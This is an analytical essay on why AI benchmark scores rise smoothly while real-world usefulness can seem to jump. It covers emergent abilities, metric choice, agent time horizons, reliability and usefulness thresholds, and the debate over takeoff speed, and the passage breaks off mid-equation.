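# Smooth AI benchmark trends and sudden jumps in real-world capability

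## What a benchmark score measures and what counts as a jump

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Scores on most benchmarks rise fairly steadily from one generation of models to the next, and analysts draw trend lines through them to judge how fast AI is improving. But people who work with the models, and people who fear them, often describe a tool that went from nearly useless to indispensable within months. Both descriptions can be accurate, depending on what the scores measure and what counts as a jump.

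Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who also led AI at Tesla, gave one of the best-known reports of this kind. In October 2025 he said of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, that "they just don't work". According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he was still doing about 80% of his programming by hand in November, but in December he left about 80% of it to agents. He thought the models had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, instead shows a steady exponential rise in the length of task that models could complete, with the models of 2025 improving at about the historical rate.

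Other programmers recall a more gradual change. *An AI Odyssey, Part 4* (2026) puts AI's share of the coding effort at 20% in August 2025 and about 60% some months later, after one round of improvement in the summer and another in the winter. *Nobody here writes code by hand any more* (Sapunov, 2026) describes the change as taking six to twelve months. All of these accounts are people's estimates of their own habits. A programmer may also wait until a tool is good enough and then switch within a week, so the share of work handed over is a poor measure of how much the tool improved. Karpathy still advised anyone with important code to watch the agents closely.

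### The basic terms

The SWE-bench Verified benchmark, for example, tests programming skill with 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Each problem is a bug report or feature request that the maintainers have since resolved. The model gets the report or request, along with the code as it stood before the maintainers changed it, and writes its own change. Hidden tests then check the changed code. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model passes a problem only if every test passes.

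An all-or-nothing metric counts an answer only if every part is right. A continuous metric gives partial credit, so small improvements show up in the score. For example, 412 + 359 = 771. A model that answers 772 scores zero under an all-or-nothing metric and two thirds under a metric that counts correct digits.

Developers also track a model's loss, a training measure of how badly it predicts text, so lower is better. Suppose the next word in a sentence is "Paris". If the model gave that word a probability of 50%, its loss on the word is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If it gave a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11. Developers average these losses over an enormous body of text.

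Training adjusts a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools, without a person directing each step. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes a typical case. Karpathy asked for a video-analysis dashboard in plain English. The agent worked for 30 minutes, solved the problems that came up and delivered the result. He said the same work would have taken a weekend three months earlier.

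METR's measure for agents is the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a success curve for each model, a line showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. For a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the curve is

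P(success) = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and α sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, it came out at 293 minutes, a little under five hours.

### Predictable loss and surprising abilities

The technical side of the dispute draws much from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. It starts from the finding that loss falls very regularly as developers increase model size, training data and computing together. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a straight line over several orders of magnitude, a relation researchers call a scaling law. Lower loss also goes with better results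 on tasks, on average.

Scores on a single task can jump as models get larger. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (weights) got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of language understanding where guessing earns 25%, the smaller versions of DeepMind's model Gopher stayed under 30%, while the full version, with 280 billion parameters, reached 60%. The scores of Google's program-writing models hardly changed as the models grew about a hundredfold, then rose from 6% to 13% when their size roughly doubled.

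Smooth trends and sudden jumps can coexist because any one task is a small part of what a model can produce. Performance on that task can change quickly while the average moves slowly. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season. None of this explains when or why a given ability will appear, and they wrote that nobody knew.

Cases like the additions became known as emergent abilities, reported as absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, with a sharp rise between. But the models compared were far apart in size. From 13 to 175 billion parameters is a factor of 13, and from 6 to 280 billion is a factor of more than 45. Considerable gradual improvement could go unseen in those gaps if no one trained a model of intermediate size. The scoring rule may also produce some of the sharpness, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues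 argued in 2023. Even so, the official *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) stated that capabilities improve overall as developers scale models up, and that growth in specific capabilities had been hard to predict.

### Three meanings of "jump"

Ganguli and colleagues described abilities that were both abrupt and unexpected, and later writers often treat the two as one property. A change can be sharp in scale, meaning performance rises steeply over a small range of model size or computing. It can also be sharp in calendar time, meaning what people can do with AI changes within weeks or months. Separately, a change can be unforeseen.

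Suppose a developer's models score zero on a bookkeeping exam up to 100 billion parameters and 80% at 200 billion. The score rises very sharply with scale. But if the developer publishes a correct forecast beforehand and then grows its models from 100 to 200 billion parameters in small steps over five years, customers see the score rise by four points a quarter, and nobody is surprised.

Suppose instead that everyone knows the score rises ten points with every doubling of model size. The developer announces a year ahead that its next model will be seven doublings larger than its last, or 128 times the size. When the model is released, the score goes from 10% to 80% overnight, even though it never rises steeply with scale and everyone knew the release date in advance.

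Under the same rule, the models could double in size every year without anyone giving them the exam until the seventh year, when a clerk tries it out of curiosity and gets a good set of accounts. The ability would have grown evenly with size and over time, and only its discovery would be sudden. This last case is plausible. Ganguli and colleagues warned that whole areas of competence may stay unknown until somebody types in the right request.

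In at least some cases, an ability that appears suddenly as models scale can be predicted from smaller models. Early work on emergence tended to assume that it couldn't be. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts the reasoning that nobody can extrapolate an ability to large models if small models show no progress on it at all. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) re-examined four tasks that earlier work had labelled emergent, plotting many more models than the original charts did. The apparent steps turned into smooth, steep S-curves. The researchers could often predict where the steep part would come, using only models that scored slightly better than chance.

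However, those four tests already existed. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* distinguishes predicting which abilities a particular model will have from predicting the full set of abilities that such models could ever develop. A curve fitted to known tasks does not help with the second problem.

A jump can occur between one system and the next, or during the training of a single system. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* reproduces a reply in which Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the pace of AI progress, says that by a jump she usually means one system doing much better than the previous one. In her view, a burst of improvement halfway through training matters only if it produces such a gap between systems. Customers also compare one system with the next, since they use finished releases and never see the training in between.

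Karpathy's report is about change over calendar time. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, also describes two such changes. AI became able to hold a reasonably coherent conversation on almost any topic at what Epoch AI calls the "ChatGPT moment", and to make a reasonable attempt at almost any coding task at the "Claude Code moment". Epoch AI does not expect to predict the next such moment exactly, but thinks researchers can place bets on which capabilities to watch.

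### Score points have no natural unit

We can call progress steady or sudden only if we measure it on a scale where equal distances mean equal amounts of progress. A thermometer is such a scale, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same step as going from 20 to 30. Benchmark scores can rank AI models, but they give very little information about the distances between them. In the same way, if one pupil gets six out of ten in mathematics and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would say 50% better.

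The distances between scores depend on which tasks the designers chose. If a benchmark has many problems of similar difficulty, a small improvement in a model will let it solve many of them at once. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, has 300 problems in its main part, so a rise of 20 percentage points means the model solved 60 more. The model may have become better at mathematics in general, or it may have picked up one technique that 60 similar problems needed. The score would be the same in both cases, so someone has to read the problems to find out which happened.

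The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, but that gain turned out to mean rather little. OpenAI's reviewers audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them (82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark). Some tests, for example, demanded a function name the problem never mentioned. Models had also seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month gain.

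OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark on which leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. By that estimate, only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so at least about ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken ones.

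On the tasks behind METR's time horizons, a comparison of each model's raw score with its published horizon shows that a difference of roughly six points corresponds to one doubling of the horizon, for example from half a day of human work to a whole day.

Combining many benchmarks into one index helps rank models, but helps much less with measuring the distance between them. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. With α set to 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the two models are three units apart. That distance depends on the assumed curve, σ. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models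 differently. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes this work as an early attempt.

Such an index does measure something real, since scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, even across subjects. Epoch AI suggests this could be because of a general factor resembling human IQ, or because companies work hard on every subject at once. Neither explanation would make the size of the gaps between models' index scores meaningful.

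Time horizons are measured in minutes, a unit with a true zero, but the measurements don't determine whether gains in capability should be counted in minutes or in doublings. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 719 minutes, against 293 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. If capability is proportional to minutes, this single upgrade added more than all AI research up to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. Counted in doublings, the increase is about 1.3, which is large but not extraordinary.

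Comparing people gives some reason to prefer measuring in doublings rather than minutes. The time a person needs rises steeply with difficulty. A doctoral student in mathematics may finish in an hour a task that would take an outsider weeks with the textbooks, but few would call the student hundreds of times more able. An employer who pays by the hour might still care about the minutes.

Benchmarks can still rank models and show whether any model has yet managed a particular thing. But a straight line on a chart of scores is weak evidence that usefulness or danger is growing evenly, and a sudden change in its slope is just as weak as evidence of a jump. Narrower questions, such as whether a model can finish a given job and at what cost, provide better evidence.

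### The argument over gradual and abrupt progress

AI researchers were debating "takeoff", the transition from the present economy to one transformed by very powerful AI, well before they discussed GPT-3's arithmetic. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that takeoff would be gradual. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and it will already change the world a great deal. He forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

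Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, went through the essay in a chat transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He granted that some quantity always changes continuously, but argued that a forerunner with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of the human brain's machinery but no space programme. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, it was almost critical, but nobody got useful power from it in that state. In Yudkowsky's view, AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, was good enough to start replacing other methods, while the original AlphaFold was not.

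Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. Developers will be optimizing AI for usefulness, so he argued that usefulness should improve more evenly. He accepted that features nobody is optimizing can change very fast. A developer who works towards a benchmark score may leave other abilities unoptimized, and those abilities could then change suddenly.

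*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, illustrates Yudkowsky's point with a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. Going from 5 to 15 in one year yields a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 in a later year transforms society. Anyone who later finds the right measure will see the same rate of progress throughout.

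The two men disagreed less about the odds than this suggests, since Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Gradual progress can also be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

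Whether AI capability grows gradually or jumps matters largely because it affects how much warning people get. When progress is visibly gradual, people can test weaker systems and prepare for stronger ones, but they have to prepare for abrupt effects in advance. Someone guarding model weights needs to know whether a model stolen six months later would be only slightly better or could do a kind of work its predecessor could not. They also need to know whether steadily rising benchmark scores are any reason to think there is still time to improve security.

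## How steady gains in accuracy can turn into sudden usefulness

Most jobs have many steps, and a mistake in one of them can spoil the result, so a small gain in accuracy on each step can turn into a large gain in finished work. Suppose a job has *n* steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent and never repaired. The chance of whole-task completion, meaning that the model finishes the job without human repair, is then *p*ⁿ.

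If a job requires 100 correct steps, a model that is 90% accurate per step finishes about one job in 38,000. At 99% it finishes 37% of jobs, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. A benchmark that tested single steps would show the last improvement as a rise of 0.9 points. The completion rate climbs from 10% to 90% as accuracy per step rises from 97.7% to 99.9%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to ask how long a job a model can manage. If it has to succeed with probability *s*, the longest job has about

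*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

steps, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a success rate of one half, 99% accuracy gives 69 steps and 99.9% gives 693. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the longest job about ten times longer, even when the accuracy score has almost no room left to rise.

Sinha and colleagues tested this on a deliberately dull task. Each model got a list of words paired with numbers, then had to look up a series of those words and add their numbers. The researchers measured the longest series each model could add in one go with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If an error is equally likely at every step, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on about 99.81% of steps and GPT-5 on about 99.99%. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step then corresponds to an 18-fold difference in length.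 Real work is messier, and the researchers describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for it.

### When errors depend on each other, and when agents repair them

In practice, errors aren't independent. In another version of the test, Sinha and colleagues gave the models one word per turn. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had gone wrong in more than half of the runs. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals they planted, the more mistakes the models made later. This also happened with larger models, but not with models trained to reason before answering.

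A change in training can therefore produce a larger jump than you would expect from single-step accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, failed at even four steps of the adding task, while DeepSeek-R1, the version that reasons first, could do more than 100.

Steps can also get harder simply because they belong to a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a small open model chains of arithmetic in which each result fed into the next calculation. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the chain had 48 steps, it got the same first 24 right in only 573. A follow-up experiment showed that most of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The effect was larger in a second model. Raising accuracy measured on short tasks to the power of *n* may therefore overestimate accuracy on long ones.

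The formula assumes that any error makes the whole job fail, but a programming agent can run the tests, read the error message and try again. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine in ten of those errors. Its effective accuracy is then 99.9% per step, so it finishes 90% of 100-step jobs instead of 37%. Better repair can therefore make an agent suddenly useful even if its first-try accuracy stays the same.

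Agents seem to have plenty of room to get better at repairing their mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one run outside that sample, an agent sent a question to the wrong colleague and spent the next 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Claude, Anthropic's model, annotated the runs. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents repair their mistakes and go on to succeed.

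### Ord's half-life model

Counting steps works for addition, but a job such as repairing a website has no obvious number of steps. The number of tool calls an agent needs may also differ a lot from the time a person needs, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with minutes of human work. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would take over the task. Its success on a task of length *t* is then

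P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*T*),

where *T* is the 50% time horizon. The formula is the one physicists use for radioactive decay, with *T* as the half-life. An agent with a horizon of one hour succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

The model also gives the horizon at any other success rate *q*. Setting 2^(−*t*/*T*) equal to *q* and solving for *t* gives

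*t* = *T* × log₂(1/*q*).

The 80% horizon is about a third of *T*, the 50% horizon, because log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32. The 99% horizon is only about *T*/69, because log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145. An agent that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of about nine minutes.

Ord compared the prediction with METR's measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15 minutes. The fit is worse for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The measured figure was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*.

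In February 2026 Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data,

P(success) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*),

in which *k* sets how the failure rate changes along the way. A value of 1 gives the half-life model, and a value below 1 means that the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. According to Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, every AI model had a *k* below 1, mostly around 0.6, and people had about 0.37. At 0.6, an agent with a ten-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks of about half a minute. But METR's own logistic curve fits the data slightly better and gives 99% horizons about twenty times as long as the new curve does. Ord called those horizons "deeply uncertain".

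Zhao objects that such curves can't show whether the risk really falls during a task. For example, a test could have equal numbers of easy tasks, with a half-life of ten hours, and hard tasks, with a half-life of one hour, each with a constant failure rate. At a length of one hour, the agent succeeds on 93% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, or 72% overall. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, 72% success at one hour would imply about 4% at ten hours. The agent instead succeeds on 25% at ten hours, because it still completes half of the easy tasks. The combined curve flattens only because nearly all the successes on long tasks are on easy ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

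Other evidence suggests that the risk may even grow during a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a failure rate that accelerates over successive steps. Zhao reanalysed repeated runs from METR's data and found no sign that the risk falls and, for some leading models, signs that it rises. That conclusion depends on the early steps of a long task being as hard as those of a short one, which was false in Zhao's own arithmetic experiments.

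### How long the crossing takes

The half-life model shows how quickly an agent goes from mostly failing at a job to mostly succeeding. Success is 10% when the job is 3.32 times as long as the horizon *T*, because 2^(−3.32) is 0.1, and 90% when the job is 0.152 times as long. For a job of fixed length, *T* must therefore grow by a factor of 3.32/0.152, or about 22, which takes 4.45 doublings. If *T* doubles every 3.6 months, going from 10% to 90% success takes 16 months.

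Going from 50% to 99% takes longer. The horizon has to grow from the length of the job to 69 times that length, which is 6.1 doublings, or 22 months. Both figures scale directly with the doubling time. Ord worked with the seven months that METR first measured, and the new value of *k* also changes the result:

| | Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | *T*/3 | *T*/7 |
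| 99% horizon | *T*/69 | *T*/1,160 |
| 10% to 90%, doubling every 3.6 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 50% to 99%, doubling every 3.6 months | 22 months | 37 months |
| 10% to 90%, doubling every 7 months | 31 months | 52 months |
| 50% to 99%, doubling every 7 months | 43 months | 71 months |

These crossings all take months, but the early part is steep. In the fastest case, success on an eight-hour job rises from 10% to 50% in about six months, reaches 90% ten months later and takes another year to reach 99%. Someone who gave up on an agent in January after it failed nine times in ten could return in July and find it succeeding half the time.

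Improvements also reach customers in steps, when they switch to a new model. METR estimated a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. On the half-life model, a customer who switched would see success on an eight-hour job rise from 33% to 63%. The Opus 4.6 estimate was very rough, however. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that the model had nearly exhausted the tasks in the test. At the bottom of that range, success would have risen only from 33% to 35%.

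If the flatter curve comes from mixing easy and hard tasks, the right-hand column describes the average over a whole test and can mislead a customer who cares about one job. In a mixture like Zhao's, each task can have a constant failure rate and complete its crossing in 16 months, but the average takes much longer because the tasks cross at different times.

The calculation also treats each doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty, which seems wrong. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model that becomes good at any of them is likely to become good at nearly all of them, so its horizon could pass through that range very quickly. Moving from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder than moving from 3 minutes to 30, although both changes multiply the horizon by ten.

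*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT, 2026) calls the steep version of this theory "crashing waves". It found a much flatter success curve on text-based office tasks, so models would become useful there even more gradually.

### How good an agent must be before it is useful

A 50% success rate is convenient to measure but has no special importance to users. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, calls it a low bar in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) and argues that reliability can't be judged from a graph of 50% horizons. He is right about work that nobody checks, but for other work, 50% may be far more than the user needs.

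Suppose a job takes *h* hours by hand, and checking the agent's attempt takes *c* hours. If the attempt is good, the user is finished. If it's bad, the user does the job by hand. The expected time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*, which is less than *h* when

*p* > *c*/*h*.

This is the user's usefulness bar, the success rate above which handing over the job saves time on average. For an eight-hour job, the bar is 12.5% if checking takes one hour and 75% if it takes six. Time spent writing instructions also counts toward *c*. The formula assumes that the check catches every failure and that running the agent costs almost nothing.

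If nobody checks the work, the cost of failure decides. Let *V* be the gain from a success and *L* the loss from a failure, both compared with doing the job by hand. The expected gain is *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and it is positive when

*p* > *L*/(*V* + *L*).

A company that saves $100 on each success and loses $900 on each failure needs an agent that succeeds more than 90% of the time to come out ahead. If each failure costs $9,900, the agent must succeed more than 99% of the time. In principle, the company could go from never using the agent to always using it as its success rate rises from 98.9% to 99.1%.

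But the benefit of delegating grows gradually, even when the decision to delegate is sudden. A user exactly at the bar gains nothing by delegating. With the eight-hour job and one-hour check, the average saving is zero at 12.5% success, three hours at 50% and 6.2 hours at 90%. A sudden change in behaviour can therefore reflect only a small change in benefit at first. Someone who started delegating long after the success rate passed the bar would notice a large benefit at once.

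Users also start delegating at different times because they need different success rates. On the half-life model, with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, the user who checks the eight-hour job would start delegating about 28 months before a company that needs 99% success on the same job. Task length spreads the change further. When the horizon is ten hours, success rates range from 90% on tasks of about an hour and a half to 10% on tasks of about 33 hours. Total usefulness across many users and tasks therefore rises much more smoothly than usefulness for any one user or task, and bottlenecks between tasks may slow the rise further. The total can still jump if many users need the same success rate, or if one new model improves performance on many tasks at once.

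Research on reliability suggests that users who need highly reliable agents may have a long wait. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over about two years. They ran every task five times, rephrased the instructions, made tools fail on purpose and asked the agents how confident they were. Accuracy had risen considerably, but overall reliability had improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on a customer service benchmark and close to zero on GAIA, which tests web research and file handling. The researchers conclude that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable when it works alone.

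Part of that result comes from what they chose to measure. Their score for consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate over repeated runs of a task. It is zero at 50% and 0.64 at both 10% and 90%, because failing nearly every time is as consistent as succeeding nearly every time. An agent that improved from 10% to 90% on a job would get the same score, although most users would notice the improvement. The researchers deliberately separated reliability from accuracy, so a flat reliability score doesn't rule out a jump in usefulness.

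Their tests of confidence matter more for the usefulness bar. If an agent can identify which of its attempts have probably failed, the user can check only those, which reduces *c*. Recent models estimate their overall success rate more realistically, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

### Cheap checks and repeated tries

When success is easy to recognise, a user can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

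1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An agent that succeeds once in a thousand tries needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. At one success in a hundred it needs 300, and at one in ten it needs 29. On tasks where one success is enough, the ability gets cheaper as accuracy rises, rather than appearing at a particular level of skill. It becomes available to each user when the required number of tries fits their budget.

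A benchmark can miss a low but useful success rate. If testers give an agent ten tries at a task it can do 1% of the time, they will record a zero in about nine tests out of ten. Someone with a larger budget and a quick way to check answers may already find the agent useful.

According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's test that are longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. A user who could recognise a correct solution and run the agent several times would therefore get considerably more out of the same model than one who had to accept the first answer.

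But the formula assumes that tries are independent, and repeated runs by the same agent tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao, citing Nguyen and Fithian, reports that all runs of a task had the same result in 83% of cases in METR's data, whereas independent runs would have agreed about 60% of the time. Real agents fall between two extremes. An agent with an average success rate of 1% might have a 1% chance on every task, or it might always solve one task in a hundred and never solve the rest, in which case the other 299 tries are wasted.

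Being able to check answers matters as much as making many attempts. Sinha and colleagues had models answer several times and took the most common answer, but the gain was marginal. If a model is right once in a hundred tries, this method will usually discard the right answer.

The cost of failed attempts also limits the length of task for which an agent is worth using. *Agent economics: a BOTEC on feasibility*, a back-of-the-envelope calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines Ord's half-life model with prices. In that model, an agent's chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It therefore needs 2^(*t*/*T*) attempts on average, so the cost per success grows exponentially with the length of the task, while the cost of human labour grows in proportion to it. An agent that is 100 times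 cheaper than a person per attempt is cheaper per success on tasks up to log₂(100), or about 6.6, times its horizon. If it is 1,000 times cheaper, the limit is about ten times its horizon.

A tenfold cut in the price of computing would make the longest worthwhile task 50% longer, while doubling the horizon would double it. Progress in reliability therefore moves this boundary much faster than falling prices do. The post slightly overstates the difference when it argues that cheaper computing can't move the boundary meaningfully.

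### Splitting long projects into pieces

Cotra suggests that beyond some length, longer jobs may stop needing longer horizons, although the theory so far implies that they always do. A one-hour task, such as debugging a failing test, is almost impossible to divide because each action depends on the one before. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has parts, but they keep affecting each other. A month-long project splits fairly well, and people almost always divide a project that takes years. Cotra compares many large projects to a school test with 100 questions, which takes a while even though no question takes more than half a minute.

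If this is right, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size. Some agents would divide up and manage the work, others would do the pieces, and good records would replace the overall picture that a human team keeps in its heads. The measured horizon could rise steadily to 80 hours, and then the limit on project size would suddenly disappear, which would be a much larger jump than any of the crossings above.

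Cotra thinks splitting a large project into smaller tasks for agents "probably won't fully work". Human teams rely on each member having some sense of the whole project, which written tickets don't fully capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people without that understanding to carry it out might itself take two months, or over 300 hours of work, so an agent limited to 80-hour tasks couldn't do the planning. Cotra still expects splitting might work surprisingly well for many software projects, because agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more documentation than people would.

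Much also depends on the word "consistently". A six-month project is roughly 1,000 hours, or 13 pieces of 80 hours. If each piece succeeds half the time and nobody catches the failures, the whole project succeeds once in about 8,000 attempts. If each piece succeeds 99% of the time, the project succeeds 88% of the time. But on the half-life model, 99% success at 80 hours requires a 50% horizon of about 5,500 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Splitting the project doesn't by itself improve the odds, because an agent that good would have the same 88% chance of completing it in one go.

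If the failure rate really falls during a task, splitting the task among several agents makes success less likely. *On economics of A(S)I agents*, another post on the same forum, argues that each fresh agent starts again at the risky early stage. With *k* at 0.6, a task that one agent completes half the time would succeed only 18% of the time if ten agents each did a tenth of it. But METR's curves can't establish that the risk falls within each task, which the argument requires.

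Splitting a task becomes valuable when someone can check the parts. If a task with a 50% chance of success and a constant failure rate is divided into ten equal parts, each part succeeds 93% of the time. If a reliable check catches the failures and the agent gets up to three fresh tries at each part, the chance of completing all ten is 99.7%. Three tries at the undivided task would give an 87.5% chance of success. Even with *k* at 0.6, the divided task would succeed 96% of the time. These calculations again assume that the tries are independent.

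In Zhao's experiments, when the model received the correct result of step 24 and did steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, its error rate fell back to the level of a short chain. Zhao adds that in practice this requires a verified intermediate result. Programmers can often get one by running tests on each part of a program. It's harder to verify half of a business strategy, or the first two months of a research project whose main idea may turn out to be wrong.

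## Re-scored benchmarks: are sudden abilities an effect of the metric?

Giving credit for parts of a job can also make a series of models seem to improve steadily, when the same models may seem to learn the work all at once if testers count only finished jobs. Researchers have argued about this effect since 2022, mostly over short tests such as sums and multiple-choice questions.

### The emergent abilities of 2022

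Wei, Tay and colleagues introduced the term "emergent ability" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). As models scale up, their scores on such an ability stay at the level of guessing and then climb well above it, which is why they described these abilities as unpredictable.

The examples came from five families of models. In the basic setting, a model read a few solved problems and then answered a new one of the same kind. The tasks included arithmetic, unscrambling words, reading the phonetic alphabet and answering questions in Persian. On a mixed arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. GPT-3 could add and subtract four- and five-digit numbers only at 175 billion parameters.

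In one task, models had to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type, later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes GPT-3's developers had proposed.

Two of the researchers also sorted by hand the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests. They listed 67 tasks as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly and 45 as ones on which no model beat guessing. They had expected more of the arithmetic tasks to be emergent. Size alone didn't determine when an ability appeared. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat guessing on 14 tasks on which the much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not do much better than guessing, possibly because it had better training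 data.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring contributed to the sudden jumps. For six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they plotted the loss on the correct answers next to the usual score. In all six, the loss improved with size even among small models that still scored near the level of guessing, so these models were making progress that didn't show up in the usual score. But the researchers doubted that this was the full explanation, partly because many emergent tasks were multiple-choice questions, which have no partly correct answers that could go uncredited.

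### How a metric can produce a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the models improve smoothly and that the researcher's choice of metric could explain the jumps.

Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a few digits. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows:

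loss(*N*) = (*N*/*c*)^(−*a*),
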